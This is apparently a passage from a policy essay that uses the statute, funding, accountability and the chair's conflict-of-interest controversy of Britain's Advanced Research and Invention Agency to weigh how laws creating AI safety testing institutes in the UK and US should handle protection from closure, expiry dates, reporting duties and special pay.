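ARIA still seems able to buy quickly. A procurement list (ARIA, 2026) gives July 2026 as both dates for a £5 million contract that ARIA planned to award by "market assessment", while the dates for an £8.3 million contract open to competition are three months apart. The list does not show how much of that speed, if any, comes from ARIA's original exemption.

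ARIA's protection against closure comes from section 8, which lets a minister dissolve it by regulations, but not until 24 February 2032, ten years after the act passed. The minister must first consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses. Parliament could close it sooner by passing an act. Once the ten years are up, ARIA will be easier to close than most statutory bodies, because ministers normally need a new act to close one.

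Section 8 does not protect ARIA's funding. The act says only that a minister "may" make grants, and Parliament approves ARIA's spending limit each year. In 2025–26, ARIA spent £152.3 million of its £183.9 million limit. It can still plan beyond a single year. Its active research agreements were worth £514.1 million at the end of 2025–26, almost three times that year's limit.

ARIA has been through one change of government and two reorganisations. It moved to the new science department within weeks of being set up in 2023. Labour reappointed its chair and increased its funding in 2025. When Andy Burnham abolished the science department in July 2026, ARIA moved to the new business and science department. It kept its own board, staff and contracts. No minister has yet tried to close it, so the ten-year bar on doing so remains untested.

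### The price in accountability

ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law has been controversial since Parliament debated the bill. In July 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that the government would not remove it. He called ARIA a "small, agile body with limited administrative capacity" and wanted it to spend its effort on research (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A peer reminded him that Labour had voted with the critics on the bill while in opposition (Westminster Brief, *ARIA*, 2025).

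Vallance pointed out that ARIA publishes who receives its programme funding, what it spends on operations and where the money goes. It also answers requests for environmental information under separate rules, and the National Audit Office audits it every year. This provides a reasonable amount of information about ARIA's spending, but is less help to someone who wants to know why it chose one team over another.

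The predicted burden that the exemption avoids is probably exaggerated. ARIA now has 86 people, and a few of them could handle many requests.

Parliament was slow to take an interest in ARIA. A Lords committee questioned its leaders in November 2024, in a session published by UK Parliament. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee first did so in September 2025, more than two and a half years after ARIA was created, according to the transcript in its *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025).

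Questions about ARIA became more frequent in 2026. In May an MP asked about its money going to companies outside Britain. Narayan replied that more than 80% of ARIA's funding went to UK-based teams and that money sent abroad came with conditions (*Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2026). In September Lord Drayson, a former science minister, pressed the chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, on why most of the partners that help ARIA turn research into businesses were American. *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that she thought the benefits of working with them outweighed the risks.

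The most serious questions were about ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would run its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, which funds AI research and had signed a collaboration agreement with the AI Security Institute the year before.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made of it and how they would stop Anthropic from benefiting from commercially valuable information. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping Clifford out of particular decisions.

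Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want his new job to become a distraction.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use ARIA's information to help it. He would now stay as chair until 6 November under tighter rules. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

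ARIA's act already let ministers make regulations on its members' conflicts of interest. McDonald's letter does not mention any such regulations and relies on a general code of conduct for board members. The weakness therefore lay less in the act than in how officials used it. Parliament also got a result within days of the announcement, without using freedom of information law.

### Whether protection and agility conflict

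ARIA is good evidence that a protected body need not be slow. Its statute bars its closure while defining its functions broadly enough to let it choose its own work.

Protection and flexibility conflict when legislators want to protect a particular activity. Suppose an act required the AI Security Institute to test every leading model for signs that people might lose control of it. This would prevent a hostile minister from dropping the work, but also prevent a sensible director from moving the testers to something more urgent. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, precise duties generally saved a larger share of posts than broad ones. ARIA's act protects no programme, so its managers could end all its AI safety research without breaking the law.

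ARIA also has an easier job than a testing institute. It gives out money, which makes few enemies, while an institute may have to tell a company or a president that a popular model is dangerous. An act as loose as ARIA's might give much less protection to a body that regularly delivered bad news.

### Provisions that would bind a testing institute

A statutory list of risks may go out of date. The seven threats listed in H.R. 9363 do not include models pursuing aims of their own. This is a serious gap, but the centre could still study such models. The June draft before the U.S. Congress also required the director to evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and to do anything else needed for the centre's general purposes.

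The more likely harm is that a small staff would do the work listed in the statute first and never get to the rest. This has not happened, since no such bill has passed. An act could reduce the danger by stating a broad purpose and only a few minimum duties. It could also let a minister add risks to the list by regulation but require a new act to remove one. The list could then keep up with the technology, and the minister could not quietly drop an embarrassing subject.

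The harm from H.R. 9363's limit of 15 specially paid experts is also predicted, but it is fairly certain if the centre grows. Congress could limit the total cost instead of the number.

The paperwork required by statute has already slowed the European AI Office, which spent much of its early effort on guidance and rules. The annual report required by the June draft of H.R. 9363 would be a far smaller job. It would cover the centre's budget and goals, gaps in its staff, the abilities of American and foreign systems, and new capabilities that could affect national security. A competent institute should know most of this anyway. Congress should require no more than this one report, but it should not drop the requirement, because without the report it may not notice if testing stops.

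Each institute is part of a larger organisation, so the government's rules on hiring, buying and records already apply to it. An act that recognised the institute but left it in that organisation would add few new procedures to slow it down. An act can also remove procedures, as ARIA's did.

Regulatory powers would add more procedural requirements. A body that can fine a company has to give it notice, listen to its objections and, if challenged, defend the decision in court. These safeguards could slow an urgent test, but Europe's enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know whether they do.

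A bar on regulating does little by itself to reduce an institute's speed or flexibility, since neither institute can regulate now. The wider ban in H.R. 9363, on using information a company gave the centre to regulate that company, could delay the response to a dangerous model. This harm, too, is only predicted, and Congress could reduce it by making an exception for imminent danger, though companies might then volunteer somewhat less information.

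Independence from ministers is harder for a testing institute than for ARIA. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the British institute works with the national security community, according to Parallel Parliament. Its testers need to know what real attackers are trying to do, and some of that information is secret. An independent institute might have more trouble getting it, although no one has tried the arrangement.

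ARIA's act is a weak model for giving the AI Security Institute access to secret information. It lets ministers give ARIA orders in the interests of national security and demand information from it, but does not entitle ARIA to any secret information. An act for the institute could expressly allow the intelligence agencies to share material with it and lend it staff. Parliament could also leave the institute inside a department and give it a statutory mission. That would keep it close to secret information and the prime minister, but also to ministers who might want a different result.

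### Where the lack of a statute slows a body

Special hiring in the United States is the clearest case. Neither the Commerce secretary nor the director of NIST can raise the agency's limit of 15 specially hired experts without Congress, so the lack of a suitable statute already restricts how fast the centre can grow.

British ministers have more flexibility because they can approve higher pay without an act of Parliament. By September 2026 the institute reportedly had more than 100 technical staff. But a later minister could withdraw those pay approvals just as easily. ARIA's staff have only slightly more protection, since ministers must approve their terms too.

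A body without its own legal identity also depends on its department for ordinary business. ARIA can sign contracts, own property, accept gifts and form companies in its own name. The AI Security Institute has to work through the Cabinet Office, as it previously did through the science department. ARIA largely avoided the problems of reorganisation that Dunlop described, because only its sponsoring department changed.

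Statutes do less to steady budgets. The institute got a multi-year settlement in the 2025 Spending Review without an act, while ARIA, which has one, still has an annual spending limit. Congress could give the American centre a steadier budget without an authorization act by appropriating money that does not expire at the end of the year.

The harm from companies doubting an institute's permanence is also mostly predicted, not observed. The companies that lobbied for the 2024 bills wanted certainty, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the American centre after a new president took office and renamed it. Uncertainty probably matters more to recruits. A researcher considering leaving a well-paid job will want to know that the new one will still exist in two years, and in early 2025 the American institute could not honestly have promised that. Nobody has published figures on how many people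 turned down jobs there.

### Expiry dates, reviews and special pay

Several of the American bills would expire after three to six years. An expiry date reassures legislators who fear creating a permanent bureaucracy. It also forces them to reconsider duties that may no longer make sense.

The disadvantage of an expiry date is that the institute's supporters have to get the law passed again, at a time they cannot choose. In July 2023 the law behind a federal programme to secure chemical plants expired because a single senator blocked a quick extension, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. An institute would also find it harder to recruit in the last year or two before its statute expired, so three years is much too short for a body that needs scarce experts.

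Instead of setting an expiry date for the institute, the act could require an independent review of its mission, staffing and powers every three years. The institute would then stay open even if legislators did nothing. They often would do nothing, which would leave outdated duties in force, but an outdated duty does less damage than closing the institute by accident. An expiry date makes more sense for a new and intrusive power, such as a right to halt a model's release.

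ARIA's act protects the agency from dissolution for ten years and makes it easier to close after that, which is almost the reverse of an expiry date. This suits a body that needs time to prove itself. But ten years is a long time in AI, and a bad institute could waste a lot of money before ministers could dissolve it. A six-year bar on dissolution would still outlast at least one British general election, which is the main danger it needs to guard against.

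Special pay and hiring authority has the strongest case of these choices, because the institutes compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Colleagues on ordinary salaries may resent it, and it brings in people who have worked for those companies and may go back. Clifford's case shows how quickly such ties can damage confidence in a public body. The act could require staff to disclose their financial interests and keep them away from tests of a recent employer's models. It should not exclude people from those companies altogether, as the American government apparently did with Collin Burns, because too few others can do the work.

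ARIA's exemption from freedom of information law is the one part of its act that a testing institute should not copy. Companies' secrets and the details of dangerous tests need protection, but a narrow exemption can cover both. The institute should still have to answer requests about who used to employ its testers, or why a report it promised was never published.
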